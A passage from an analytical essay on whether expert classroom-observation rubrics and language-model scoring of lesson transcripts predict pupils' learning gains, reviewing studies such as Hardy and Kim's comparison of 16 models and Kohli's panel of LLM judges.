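Narrower measures may do better than broad ratings. *The NCTE Transcripts* (2022), which describes the collection of classroom transcripts that Hardy and Kim later used, trained software to count particular things that teachers and pupils said. Each additional question that focused pupils on their own thinking, counted per seven-and-a-half-minute segment, was associated with value added 23% of a standard deviation higher. For each additional instance of pupils reasoning aloud, value added was 19% of a standard deviation higher.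 The share of talk that came from pupils was not related to value added. These are associations, and better teachers may do more of everything, but the results suggest that a transcript contains at least some information about learning.

### Why the baseline does not travel

A single correlation for a rubric can hide large differences between groups of pupils. Walkington and Marder (2013), in *Classroom Observation and Value-Added Models Give Complementary Information*, analysed 982 of the MET mathematics videos using a rubric they had developed, the UTeach Observation Protocol. Their 99 raters had an average of 19 years' teaching experience. The lesson features associated with the largest test gains in sixth grade were associated with the smallest in fifth grade. An evaluator who pooled the two grades would see little relation and might wrongly conclude that those features did not matter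 in either grade.

Place also matters. *Relationships between Observations of Elementary Mathematics Instruction and Student Achievement* (Lynch, Chin and Blazar, 2017) covers 298 teachers and 6,780 pupils in five districts. The researchers added each teacher's MQI score for "ambitious instruction", such as drawing out pupils' explanations, to an equation like the one above. The table shows the change in pupils' test scores that went with an MQI score one standard deviation higher, and the researchers' judgement of how demanding each state test was.

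| District | State test | Researchers' own test | Demand of state test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.035 | High |
| 2 | 0.126 | 0.095 | High |
| 3 | −0.004 | 0.046 | Medium |
| 4 | −0.053 | 0.021 | Medium to low |
| 5 | 0.028 | −0.015 | Medium to low |

On the state tests, only the results for districts 1 and 2 were statistically significant. Those districts are in the same state and took the same test, on which nearly a quarter of the questions required an extended answer. The tests in districts 4 and 5 were entirely multiple choice. This difference may be part of the explanation, if ambitious teaching builds skills that only a demanding test measures. It cannot fully explain the results, because districts 2 and 5 also differed significantly on the researchers' own test, which was the same everywhere. Districts 1 and 2 also shared an inquiry-based curriculum and matching teacher training.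 Whatever the cause, a developer who validated a rubric in district 2 and used it in district 4 would be relying on a relation that might not exist there.

Hill and colleagues gave experts more freedom, asking them to predict value added directly. Twelve raters worked in three groups, one per district. Each group watched at least five lessons by each of nine teachers without knowing the teachers' results, discussed what they had seen, and ranked the nine. The rank correlations with value added were −0.47, 0.02 and 0.66. The groups put about half of the 27 teachers in the correct band (high, middle or low), compared with the third expected from guessing. They ranked seven teachers high who were actually low, or low who were actually high.

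With only nine teachers per district, all three correlations are imprecise. The raters' notes are more informative. In the district with the negative correlation, the raters settled disagreements by looking at how much pupils investigated and explained ideas. Across all 27 teachers, scores for this kind of inquiry had no clear relation with value added, while scores for efficient use of lesson time correlated with it at 0.45. The raters valued inquiry and gave it more weight than use of lesson time, even though their lesson-time scores were a useful signal of value added.

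A recent experiment shows that even close agreement between two expert rubrics proves little. In *Should Teacher Observation Systems be Used for Making High-Stakes Decisions?*, Strong, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 18 experienced teacher educators to three observation systems, six to each. All three groups scored videos from the same set of 30 fourth-grade mathematics lessons by student teachers. T-TESS and TAP, both widely used in Texas, require raters to judge quality on five-point scales, while RATE requires them to count instances of six behaviours. Pupils took a test just before and just after each lesson, so the outcome reflected that lesson rather than a whole year of teaching.

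T-TESS and TAP scores correlated with each other at 0.79, but their correlations with learning were −0.05 and −0.04. If one of those sets of scores had come from a language model, its developers would have reported excellent agreement with experts. RATE scores correlated with learning at 0.29, even though RATE raters agreed with one another less than raters using the other rubrics did.

RATE's advantage is uncertain. Only 22 lessons had usable test results, so its correlation could be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.63, a range that easily includes the other two correlations. Two of the researchers helped create RATE. The raters' training and the method of calculating scores also differed between the systems, so the experiment cannot show that any advantage came from counting.

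Researchers need about 120 teachers for a correlation of 0.18 to be two standard errors from zero, and about 490 for a correlation of 0.09. The MET project was large enough to detect correlations of this size, unlike the two small studies. The small studies' results are compatible with the MET figures and should not replace them.

### What to ask of a system

With an expert baseline of 0.18, trained observers cannot identify the best teachers from a lesson or two, so nobody should expect a system to do so. It is reasonable to expect the system to predict learning at least as well as the observers do, given the same lessons and the same amount of material.

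If a CLASS average over two lessons correlates with value added at 0.18, one observer's score for one lesson should correlate at only about 0.15, because its reliability is 0.31, while the two-lesson average's is 0.47. A system that reads one transcript should be compared with the lower correlation. A system that averages 20 transcripts should exceed both correlations, because averaging removes much of the noise.

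Schools can also predict test gains without observers. The Gates Foundation found that the best single predictor of a teacher's value added was the teacher's value added with another class. If a school already has those results, a system that only matches the observers adds little to the school's ability to predict test gains. Its scores would need another use, such as giving teachers feedback on what to change.

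### The outcome is also a proxy

A critic could accept all these numbers and still deny that they count against the experts, because value added is itself only a proxy for education. Walkington and Marder point out that if people define good teaching as whatever raises test scores, value added is perfect by definition, and every other measure can at best approximate it. But schools also want pupils to work well in groups and present projects aloud, and an observer can assess these skills better than a written test can.

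The timing of the tests is another problem. Walkington and Marder argue that the value of schooling depends on what pupils can do at the end of twelfth grade. A teacher who drills a class for this year's test may raise its scores but leave the pupils less prepared for later work. If a teacher spends months on difficult concepts, the gains may appear only after the pupils have left the class. The reversal between fifth and sixth grade may reflect this. On this view, a low correlation between observers' ratings and test gains shows only that two proxies disagree. The observers may be the better judges, so a system that matches their ratings but not the test gains might be right.

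There is good evidence that an evaluator who looked only at test scores would miss much of what some teachers achieve. In a 2025 article in Kappan, Ben Backes and colleagues calculated two value-added measures for about 8,000 Massachusetts teachers, one from test scores and the other from attendance, grades and behaviour. The two were not strongly correlated. Pupils of teachers who raised test scores were more likely to attend a selective college, and pupils of teachers who improved the other outcomes were more likely to go to college at all. Lower-achieving pupils benefited most from the second group of teachers.

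But the critic's argument does not show that the experts detect what the tests miss. Test results at least have known links to later life. Backes and colleagues cite research in which pupils of teachers with high test-based value added earned more as adults. If observers see some other quality that matters to pupils, it should show up in another result, such as attendance, a test of concepts, pupils' own reports or progress two years later. These measures are all flawed, but in different ways. A test's narrowness doesn't distort attendance figures, and a teacher's likeability can raise pupil survey scores without raising test results. If a rubric predicts several of these measures, its success is therefore unlikely to come from the flaws of any one.

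The MET data suggest that such outcomes often go together. The researchers combined Framework for Teaching scores, pupil surveys and state test gains into one measure. When teachers scored in the top quarter on this measure, pupils in their other classes gained 4.5 months more on the test of mathematical concepts than pupils of teachers in the bottom quarter, and reported more effort and enjoyment. Because the measure includes surveys and test gains, this result does not show that the Framework scores alone predict these outcomes. But it weakens the argument that teachers who raise test scores generally do so by sacrificing understanding or enjoyment.

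Evaluators should report the outcomes separately before combining them. If a rubric correlates at r₁ and r₂ with two outcomes, and the outcomes correlate with each other at ρ, its correlation with their average (once both are on the same scale) is

(r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2ρ).

With both correlations at 0.18 and ρ at 0.45, the rubric's correlation with the average is 0.21, a small improvement over either outcome alone. If the rubric predicts one outcome at 0.18 and the other not at all, the correlation is 0.11, which could be mistaken for weak prediction of both. Any average also depends on a judgement about what matters. The MET researchers recommended giving test gains between a third and a half of the weight in rating teachers, and a school that cares most about attendance could reasonably choose different weights.

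Using a measure that predicts a good mix of outcomes does not necessarily improve those outcomes. Strong and colleagues describe a $575 million programme that put the MET findings into practice. Its school systems used the new measures in staffing decisions, but after six years the programme had not met its goals for achievement or graduation. Incomplete implementation and changes in state policy may partly explain this.

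### If the rubric predicts none of the outcomes

A study may find no correlation between a rubric's scores and any outcome on the evaluator's list. If the study was too small to detect a correlation of 0.1 or 0.2, the evaluator still doesn't know whether the rubric works. If it was large enough, supporters of the rubric can propose another outcome, but they should name it first and then test whether the rubric predicts it.

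They can also argue that what the rubric describes is worth having for its own sake. One of Gill and colleagues' ten dimensions, a supportive learning environment, covers warmth, respect and the absence of yelling or bullying. A school may want these whether or not they raise marks. For that part of the rubric, the expert score measures the goal itself rather than a proxy, so agreement with careful experts is the right test of a system.

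Without such an argument, an evaluator can't infer a system's impact from its agreement with the experts. If the experts' scores are uncorrelated with the outcome, a system that correlates with those scores at 0.65 could correlate with the outcome at anything from −0.76 to 0.76, by the formula for ordinary correlations. The evaluator would have to test the system against the outcome directly, and could leave the expert scores out.

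## Scoring lessons with language models: the classroom study

Hardy and Kim had 16 language models score lesson transcripts, then compared each model's ranking of the lessons with the experts' ranking and with the pupils' learning gains. Few researchers could make this comparison, because only two major studies have both expert ratings and learning gains for the same classrooms, and the data from one of them, the MET project, are not public.

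### How the models scored the lessons

The transcripts come from fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons in four American school districts. Hardy and Kim reused a test set that Wang and Demszky (2023) built for *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?* to test whether ChatGPT could give teachers useful feedback. Wang and Demszky split the transcripts into segments to match the periods that human raters had scored, but they did so by dividing the lines of speech into equal groups, so a segment may not cover exactly the minutes the raters watched. They also left out transcripts in which 10% or more of the pupils' contributions contained inaudible words, because ChatGPT read too much into the gaps. In one case it suggested that a pupil whose answer was inaudible might feel ignored.

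Each model scored seven rubric items. The CLASS items were positive climate, behaviour management and instructional dialogue (discussion that builds pupils' understanding step by step). The MQI items were the teacher's explanations, remediation of pupils' errors, pupils' questioning and reasoning, and imprecise mathematical language. The models rated remediation from 1 to 3, using a prompt that described a good teacher as one who gets to the root of a misunderstanding instead of just correcting the procedure.

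Hardy and Kim used three versions of each prompt. One gave only the basic instructions, one added details from the rubric, and one told the model to reason step by step before scoring. In all, they collected 103,148 ratings. The models included LearnLM, a Google model focused on education, and top performers from two public rankings, one of which is based on a test of teaching knowledge. The models that Hardy and Kim name, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the stronger models released since.

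The main analysis covers four of the seven items: behaviour management, instructional dialogue, remediation and imprecise language. Hardy and Kim chose them to represent different aspects of teaching, and reversed the scores for imprecise language so that a higher score always meant better teaching. For each model and item, they calculated Kendall's tau between the model's scores and the expert scores, and between the model's scores and value added. They corrected the value-added correlations for noise in the value-added measures.

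### What the models had to beat

Whether a tau of 0.05 with learning counts as a failure depends on what else is achievable, so Hardy and Kim calculated the same statistic for several other ways of ranking lessons.

The taus between the experts' own scores and learning were 0.07 for behaviour management, 0.02 for instructional dialogue, 0.12 for imprecise language and 0.02 for remediation. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.12 means that the scores order 56% of pairs correctly, and 0.02 means 51%. (The values in the study's main comparison are slightly different, at 0.14 and 0.06 for the two CLASS items and 0.11 and 0.03 for the two MQI items.) These taus were bound to be small because they compare a rating of a few minutes' teaching with a year's learning.

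Hardy and Kim ran seven tests on each item to check whether the experts' scores contained any signal. One test was whether the highest-scoring quarter of lessons had larger gains than the lowest-scoring quarter. Three items passed all seven tests, and remediation passed five.

Hardy and Kim also tried ranking the more experienced teacher higher in every pair. This gave a tau of about zero for the CLASS items and 0.04 for the MQI items, so for remediation, years of experience were a slightly better guide to learning than the experts' scores. Ranking teachers by their value added in an earlier year gave a rough ceiling for tau. To check that the task was possible from a transcript, they also included much smaller models trained on expert ratings of these lessons.

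### Closer to the experts but no closer to learning

Hardy and Kim plotted each model's agreement with learning against its agreement with the experts. The points did not rise from left to right, so agreement with the experts was not a good guide to impact. Many of the models that agreed better with the experts had more negative taus with learning.

Some smaller or older models agreed less with the experts, but their scores correlated slightly more with student learning. In the examples Hardy and Kim looked at, these models often seemed not to be applying the rubric. They may have been picking up superficial features of the transcripts that happened to correlate with larger learning gains in this sample. A school could not count on the same features to predict gains elsewhere.

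Longer reasoning made no measurable difference to either kind of agreement. Hardy and Kim compared models built on the same base, such as DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, and DeepSeek-V3.1. The step-by-step prompt gave similar results. More reasoning helps when a model has the right criteria but makes mistakes in applying them. These models may have had the wrong criteria, in which case they would only apply them more thoroughly by reasoning for longer.

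In a further analysis, Hardy and Kim adjusted the learning gains for many other influences and averaged the taus over all the models. The table shows these averages beside the experts' figures.

| Item | Experts' tau with learning | Models' average tau after adjustment | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour management | 0.07 | −0.356 | −0.426 to −0.287 |
| Instructional dialogue | 0.02 | −0.139 | −0.210 to −0.069 |
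| Imprecise language (reversed) | 0.12 | −0.181 | −0.230 to −0.131 |
| Remediation of errors | 0.02 | −0.233 | −0.282 to −0.183 |
| All seven items | – | −0.156 | −0.205 to −0.107 |

The averages for the other three items were also negative, from −0.124 for pupils' questioning and reasoning to −0.212 for explanations. Without ties, a tau of −0.356 would mean that the models put about two pairs in three in the wrong order. A head teacher who used such scores to find colleagues good at managing behaviour would do worse than by choosing at random.

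The two columns of taus are not strictly comparable, because the experts' figures come from the simpler analysis without the adjustments. But the adjustments did not create the negative results. For remediation, the typical model's tau was about −0.15 even without them.

### What partial agreement can show

Hardy and Kim found that choosing the model that agreed most with the experts would not have helped a school choose the one that best tracked learning. They did not find a system that scores lessons just as experts do but selects the wrong ones, because the models matched the experts only partly. The models in their study agreed with one another far more than with the experts, and Wang and Demszky had earlier found low correlations between ChatGPT's scores and the human scores on every item.

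This result is weaker than the phrase "proxy alignment without impact alignment" might suggest, but it matters more in practice. Developers usually have several imperfect models rather than a perfect copy of an expert, and they pick the one that agrees best with the raters, assuming it will also be the most useful.

Because the models agree only partly with the experts, counting pairs sets only loose limits on how their scores could correlate with learning. For behaviour management, if there were no ties, a model with a tau of 0.3 with the experts could have a tau with learning anywhere from −0.63 to 0.77.

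The pattern in the plot cannot continue to perfect agreement, though, because a model that matched the experts perfectly would have their small positive taus. Its tau for behaviour management would be 0.07, which is better than −0.356 but still not much use for choosing teachers.

### Text instead of video

The models did worst on behaviour management, which is unsurprising because they only read transcripts of what people said, while the experts watched the lessons. A transcript doesn't show a teacher settling a class with a look. If it is full of polite reminders, it might come from a skilful teacher or from a class that keeps misbehaving.

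GPT-5, a newer model, showed a similar weakness when Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *I Code or AI Code*, used it to score transcripts of 87 observations from 38 kindergarten classrooms in Hong Kong on the full CLASS rubric. Its scores were closer to those of human raters for emotional support and quality of feedback than for classroom organization, which includes behaviour management. Fong and colleagues chose recordings with clear speech and mostly a single teacher, excluding 83% of the videos, so ordinary classrooms would probably be harder to score. They conclude that transcript scoring may suit preliminary screening, but they compared the scores only with those of human raters, not with what the children learned. Hardy and Kim's results are a reason to make that second comparison before using the scores for screening.

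Yet transcripts do contain information about learning. *Measuring Teaching Practices at Scale* describes automated measures of nearly 1,000 transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade English lessons. Higher scores on one measure, of how much the teacher dominated the lesson, were consistently associated with lower value added. *Evaluating Teacher Performance* (2025), a conference abstract from Texas Tech University, summarises experiments in which people tried to identify teachers who had raised achievement. They did no better than chance when they relied on intuition, but they did beat chance when they counted specific behaviours, and were just as accurate with transcripts as with video. In the latest experiment, an AI system outperformed 100 people on some measures but not on others.

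Missing information also cannot easily explain a negative tau, since random error only moves a tau towards zero. Segments that don't line up exactly with the minutes the raters watched cannot easily explain it either. That mismatch lowers agreement with the experts, who scored a particular quarter of an hour, but it has less effect on agreement with value added, because a teacher's value added is the same for every segment of the year.

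Asking trained raters to score the transcripts without the video would help find the cause. If their scores still had the small positive relation with learning, the problem would be in how the models process the text. If the relation disappeared or became negative, even experts would judge these lessons poorly from text alone.

The choice of transcripts is another concern. Leaving out lessons with many inaudible pupils probably removed some of the noisiest classrooms, which differ most in how well the teacher manages behaviour. The experts' and models' rankings of the remaining lessons would depend more on fine distinctions. Hardy and Kim acknowledge that the way the test set was built may have introduced confounding factors.

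### Many ratings but few outcomes

If 16 models each score a segment with three prompts on seven items, that segment produces 336 ratings, so the study's 103,148 ratings cover only about 307 segments per item. These segments are not all independent, because two segments by the same teacher in the same year share one learning gain.

The standard adjustment for shared outcomes gives the effective sample size:

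effective n = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of segments, m is the number per teacher, and ρ is the correlation between a model's scores for two segments by the same teacher. If a model gives a teacher's segments unrelated scores (ρ = 0), each segment counts as a separate piece of evidence. If it always gives them the same score (ρ = 1), only the number of teachers counts.

The effect depends heavily on how many teachers are in the test set. Hardy and Kim note that the models' ratings typically cover one section of a lesson, with little overlap between teachers, which would be the favourable case. But Wang and Demszky describe picking ten transcripts at random for each rubric. The table is for 300 segments and an assumed ρ of 0.3. The last column shows how far a single model's tau must be from zero to exceed two standard errors, using the approximate standard error for a tau near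 zero without ties, 2/(3√n).

| Teachers | Segments per teacher | Effective sample | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.08 |
| 150 | 2 | 231 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 10 | 81 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 30 | 31 | 0.24 |

A tau of −0.15 for a single model would be fairly good evidence of a negative relation if the study had 150 or more teachers, but with ten it could easily be chance. Ties make tau even less reliable for the MQI items. If 90% of segments received the lowest score, only 18% of pairs would have different scores, and the result would depend entirely on those pairs.

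Averaging over models doesn't solve the problem. All 16 models scored the same lessons, so if the sample happened to include a few warm, fluent teachers whose classes had a bad year, every model that gives higher scores for warmth and fluency would look worse. Adding more models would make the average more precise but wouldn't add any teachers. The confidence intervals for the adjusted averages are narrow, often 0.05 on either side. Unless they allow fully for the small number of separate outcomes, they make the result look more certain than it is.

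The experts' baseline is also less certain than the reported confidence interval suggests. For behaviour management, the lower end of the 90% interval is 0.06, just below the estimate of 0.07. An interval that narrow would require roughly 2,000 or more independent observations, but the entire transcript collection covers only 317 teachers. With wider intervals, the values of 0.07 and 0.12 would probably remain positive, but the two values of 0.02 would not be distinguishable from zero. It is therefore safer to say that the experts' scores for instructional dialogue and remediation had almost no relation with learning than to treat them as a success that the models failed to match.

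These problems weaken the exact figures more than the main conclusion. The study provides no evidence that agreement with experts leads to agreement with learning, which anyone relying on expert agreement would need. A larger sample would be more likely to shrink the negative taus towards zero than to make them strongly positive.

### What the adjustments remove

Hardy and Kim adjusted for other influences in two stages. They first used the expert ratings to estimate how typical each segment was of the teacher's work. They then predicted each teacher's value added from that estimate, the district, grade, class size, time of year, the pupils' earlier results, and the shares of pupils who were in special education, learning English or from low-income families. They compared the models' scores only with the part of value added that this prediction did not explain.

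The list also includes three measures of the teacher: knowledge of mathematics for teaching, knowledge of common misconceptions, and accuracy in predicting how pupils will perform. Hardy and Kim wanted to isolate the effect of what an observer can see in a lesson. But teachers who know their subject well are likely to explain it better, and pupils learn more from better explanations. Removing the effect of teachers' knowledge therefore also removes part of what a good lesson score should measure.

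A simple calculation with ordinary correlations shows what this can do. If K is the teacher's knowledge, the correlation between a system's scores and the remaining part of learning is

[r(S, Y) − r(S, K) · r(K, Y)] / √(1 − r(K, Y)²).

Suppose the scores correlate at 0.02 with learning and 0.3 with teachers' knowledge, and that knowledge correlates at 0.2 with learning. The result is (0.02 − 0.06)/0.98, or −0.04. A system whose scores rose slightly with learning now appears slightly harmful, because it correctly gave higher scores to more knowledgeable teachers.

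In these data, however, the effect is probably small. An increase of one standard deviation in mathematical knowledge was associated with only 0.01 more value added, while the unexplained part of value added had a standard deviation of 0.12. With the other factors held constant, the correlation between knowledge and value added is therefore about 0.1 at most. A model whose scores correlated at 0.3 with knowledge would then lose about 0.03, far too little to account for −0.356 or even −0.156.

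Adjusting for the make-up of classes has a similar drawback. If schools give their best teachers the most advanced classes, the adjustment removes some of the teachers' real effect along with the advantage of having those pupils. But without any adjustment, a model could look good just by recognising classes that were already doing well. Neither analysis is clearly right, so it helps that both gave similar patterns. The unadjusted taus are the better guide to how the scores would work in a school, since a head teacher choosing between two colleagues would not adjust for how much each of them knows.

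### Small models trained on the same lessons

*Measuring Teaching with LLMs* (Hardy, 2025), an earlier study of the same classroom collection, reports more favourable results. Hardy trained small specialised models to predict the experts' ratings on all 25 items of the two rubrics. Each model started from sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each sentence. The full collection contains 779,107 ratings of 1,762 lessons, though some lessons have no transcript.

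The best of these models reached correlations above 0.65 with the expert scores on CLASS and exceeded the average agreement between human raters on MQI. They came much closer to the experts than general-purpose models had. Hardy also measured how well the models' scores tracked student learning, using canonical correlation, which finds the weighted combination of the 25 scores that best matches a weighted combination of the value-added measures. For these models, that correlation rose during training as their agreement with the experts grew.

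For some items, the relation between a model's scores and student learning rose early in training and then fell, while the model kept getting better at predicting the experts' ratings. Hardy suggests that the models first learned a general picture of good teaching and then began to fit the raters' habits on particular items. If so, the model that best predicts student learning would come from stopping training before agreement with the experts peaks.

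Hardy's positive result for the scores as a whole shows that the models' scores contain information about learning, but not that a teacher with higher scores tends to be more effective. Canonical correlation fits the weights to the outcomes, and the weights can be negative. If all 25 scores were higher for teachers whose pupils learned less, the method would give them negative weights and still produce a positive correlation. Combining 25 scores can also produce some chance agreement in any modest sample. A school that added up the scores in the usual way might get a much weaker relation, or a negative one.

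This makes the two studies easier to reconcile. In both, scores for individual items are an unreliable guide to learning, but the transcripts contain information that could be useful. The studies differ on what happens as agreement with experts improves, but Hardy followed specialised models through their training, while Hardy and Kim compared finished general-purpose models that had learned about teaching mostly from other kinds of text. A specialised model that moves closer to the experts may be learning to recognise good lessons, whereas a general-purpose model may agree with them more because it is better at recognising how good lessons usually sound.

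### The German lessons

A German study, *Validating automated assessments of teaching effectiveness using multimodal data* (Fütterer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), used a separate set of classrooms. The researchers trained machine-learning models on video, sound and transcripts of 92 lessons on quadratic equations, taught by 46 teachers to 1,132 pupils. The models scored 18 aspects of teaching and were more accurate than human raters on 11 of them. Accuracy was measured as closeness to a reference score that also came from human ratings, so the result shows strong proxy alignment but is not evidence of impact alignment.

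Fütterer and colleagues also asked whether experts found the scores plausible. According to Rivedal's *New research reveals whether AI can judge teaching as well as people*, an article from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, two trained reviewers found the automated scores slightly more plausible than the human ones on average. The reviewers preferred the human scores for classroom management, where the American models also did badly. But this test is another measure of agreement with experts, so it would not reveal an error that the reviewers and the models shared.

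The pupils took a mathematics test before and after the lessons, so the researchers could also look at learning. Fütterer and colleagues call the predictive validity of the automated scores inconsistent, and Rivedal describes some positive links with pupils' performance, some negative ones and many aspects with no link. These descriptions are fairer than the one in LEAD Graduate School & Research Network's *Can an Algorithm Recognize High‑Quality Teaching?* (2026), an article from the University of Tübingen, which stresses that only the automated scores had systematic links with performance, while the human ratings had none. With 18 aspects and the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance alone, and more if the researchers tested several versions of the model.

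*Multimodal Assessment of Classroom Discourse Quality* (2025) gives detailed figures for three of the aspects, based on the same German lessons. Two human raters scored each lesson in 16-minute segments. Their agreement averaged 0.33 on weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A model using text and sound reached 0.38 against the raters' average scores. The table shows how the human and automated scores correlated with pupils' test results after the lessons.

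| Aspect | Human raters | Text | Text and sound | Text, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of discourse | −0.007 | −0.043 | −0.087 | 0.050 |
| Questioning | 0.059 | 0.031 | 0.001 | −0.043 |
| Explanations | −0.058 | 0.099 | 0.083 | −0.026 |

For the nature of discourse, which measures how far pupils rather than the teacher drive the discussion, the model with text and sound agreed best with the raters (0.49) and had the most negative correlation with test results. For explanations, the text model agreed best with the raters (0.32) and had the highest correlation with test results, even though the raters' own scores correlated negatively with those results. Although trained only to imitate the raters, the model may have learned something about explanations that mattered for the test and that the raters scored inconsistently, in which case its departures from their scores helped.

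All these correlations are weak, however, and the effective sample is smaller than the 958 pupils they cover, because there were only 46 teachers, with about 21 pupils each, and all the pupils in a class share the same teaching score. The formula for the effective sample size applies again, this time with ρ as the similarity of test results within a class. If ρ is 0.2, the 958 pupils are equivalent to about 190 independent ones, and a correlation would have to be about 0.14 from zero to exceed two standard errors. None of the correlations in the table is that large, although the three model correlations furthest from zero for discourse and explanations (−0.087, 0.083 and 0.099) would be statistically significant if every pupil were independent. The correlations also use test results after the lessons without subtracting what pupils already knew, so a model could do well just by giving higher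 scores to classes that started ahead.

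## Whether another model, prompt or vote closes the gap

When a model's lesson scores are negatively correlated with learning, a developer will usually try combining several models by vote, switching models or rewriting the prompt before collecting more data. Hardy and Kim tried all three on the classroom transcripts, and none reliably brought the scores closer to learning. Simple mathematics explains most of their voting results. Their estimate that the choice of model and prompt matters little is harder to accept, because the error they measured may depend more on the spread of the scores than on what pupils learned.

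### How alike the models are

A vote helps most when the voters make different mistakes. In the classroom study, the 16 models' scores were more closely related to one another than to the experts' scores. Hardy and Kim measured this with distance correlation, a statistic that is zero only when two sets of scores are unrelated in every way. It is high when lessons that are far apart on one rater's scale are also far apart on the other's. Because it ignores the direction of the gaps, two raters who ranked the lessons in exactly opposite orders would also get a high value.

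Each model's scores for different items also correlated more strongly with each other than the experts' scores did. For example, a model that rated a lesson highly for its mathematical language tended to rate it highly for dealing with pupils' errors too. Hardy and Kim infer that the models rely on one general impression of good teaching instead of the separate qualities in the rubrics. They attribute this to training, since all the models learned to predict text largely from the Internet, where transcripts of real primary school lessons are very rare. This explanation is plausible, but they did not compare these models with large models trained on different text.

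The models could agree with one another more than with the experts either because they share a mistake or because they are more accurate than the experts. Expert scores contain a lot of random error, while the models ran at a setting that makes their answers as repeatable as possible. In the MET project, one CLASS observer's score for one lesson had a reliability of only 0.31. Two models that measured lesson quality perfectly would correlate at 1 with each other, but each would correlate with that observer at only √0.31, or 0.56. The learning gains are evidence against the models being more accurate, since the scores that the models had in common tended to go with smaller gains.

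### What a vote does to a shared error

Hardy and Kim combined models in two ways. One was a weighted average,

S = Σ wₖSₖ / Σ wₖ,

where Sₖ is the score from model k and wₖ is that model's result on a test of teaching knowledge. The other was a unanimous vote, which kept only the transcripts that three models had scored identically.

Combining models by weighted average or unanimous vote usually made the correlation with learning worse. For remediation of pupils' errors, the median tau with learning was about −0.15 for single models and −0.28 for weighted averages. For behaviour management, unanimous votes had taus below −0.2, while the results for single models were more spread out.

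To see why averaging can do this, put every model's scores on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose each of K models correlates at r with the outcome and at ρ with each of the other models. The covariance of the averaged score with the outcome is still r, because the average of K equal numbers is the same number. But the averaged score varies less than a single model's scores do, because the models' individual quirks partly cancel out. Its variance is (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K. Dividing the covariance by the square root of this variance gives

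r(average, Y) = r × √[K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)].

With r = −0.15, ρ = 0.6 and K = 16, the denominator is 1 + 15 × 0.6 = 10. The multiplier is √1.6, or 1.26, so the correlation becomes −0.19. The multiplier is greater than 1 unless the models are identical, so averaging strengthens a correlation without changing its sign. An r of +0.15 would become +0.19.

The table gives the correlation of the averaged score with the outcome when each model's own correlation is −0.15.

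| Correlation between models (ρ) | 3 models | 16 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.22 | −0.30 | −0.34 |
| 0.4 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.24 |
| 0.6 | −0.18 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

The formula explains the direction of Hardy and Kim's result more easily than its size. For averaging to move the correlation from −0.15 to −0.28, 16 models would have to correlate with one another at only about 0.24. Averaging three models could not produce that change even if their scores were uncorrelated. But the formula is for ordinary correlations, and tau also depends on ties. Remediation has a three-point scale, so a single model gives many lessons the same score. Averaging several models' scores breaks some of these ties, which can move tau further from zero.

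The weights probably made little difference. If the models' scores on the knowledge test ranged from 60% to 90%, the best model would count only 1.5 times as much as the worst, and the weighted score would be close to a plain average. That would also explain why Hardy and Kim got similar results with weights from other tests. The experiment is good evidence that pooling these models does not help, but weak evidence about whether models that know more about teaching judge it better.

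The results from unanimous votes call for more caution. Dropping the transcripts on which models disagree changes the set of lessons, so these results are not directly comparable with those from single models. Three models will also rarely give the same rating on a seven-point scale unless they are very similar, so few lessons may be left to compare.

Averaging strengthens agreement with the experts in the same way. If each model correlated with the expert scores at 0.30, an average of 16 models with ρ = 0.6 would correlate with them at 0.38. A developer who checked the average only against the expert scores would see a clear improvement, even though the average's correlation with learning had become more negative.

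In this sample, reversing the models' average rating, so that the lessons they rated lowest ranked highest, would have beaten the experts on remediation by a wide margin. But a school that wanted to do this would need learning gains from its own classes to know whether the relation between ratings and gains was negative there too. The classroom study may have included too few teachers to show whether it holds in other schools.

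### Nine judges with two votes

Voting also disappoints on tasks where the individual models do quite well. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine LLM judges (language models that score or classify work) from seven developers. Each judge decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people.

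The judges' errors correlated with one another at 0.39 on average. The expression under the square root in the averaging formula gives the effective number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

Adding judges to the panel could not raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6, if the new judges' errors were as closely related as those of the existing judges. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

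More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes hardly helped. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and using a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, much more often than the panel overall. Unanimity was therefore informative, but independent judges would have been right on almost every such pair. The judges in this experiment were usually right, whereas the models' average relation with learning in the classroom data was negative, so their agreement there could not be read the same way. Kohli could also identify the best judge because the correct answers were available, but a school without data on learning gains would not know which model to pick.

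Shared errors are a problem when choosing a judge as well as when pooling several. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), the researchers wanted a cheap model to assess an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They kept candidates whose scores resembled those of two commercial models. The two commercial models' scores correlated with each other at between 0.34 and 0.58, depending on the measure of quality. One of these models flagged invented claims in 39 responses that none of the other four judges had flagged. Without expert grades, the researchers could not tell whether it had caught errors the others missed or was too strict.

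DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that judges with a shared bias can agree and still be wrong, and they plan an expert review. If developers used a similar screen to choose models for scoring lessons, it would favour models with the shared bias and could reject one that disagreed with the rest for good reasons.

### How to divide error among its sources

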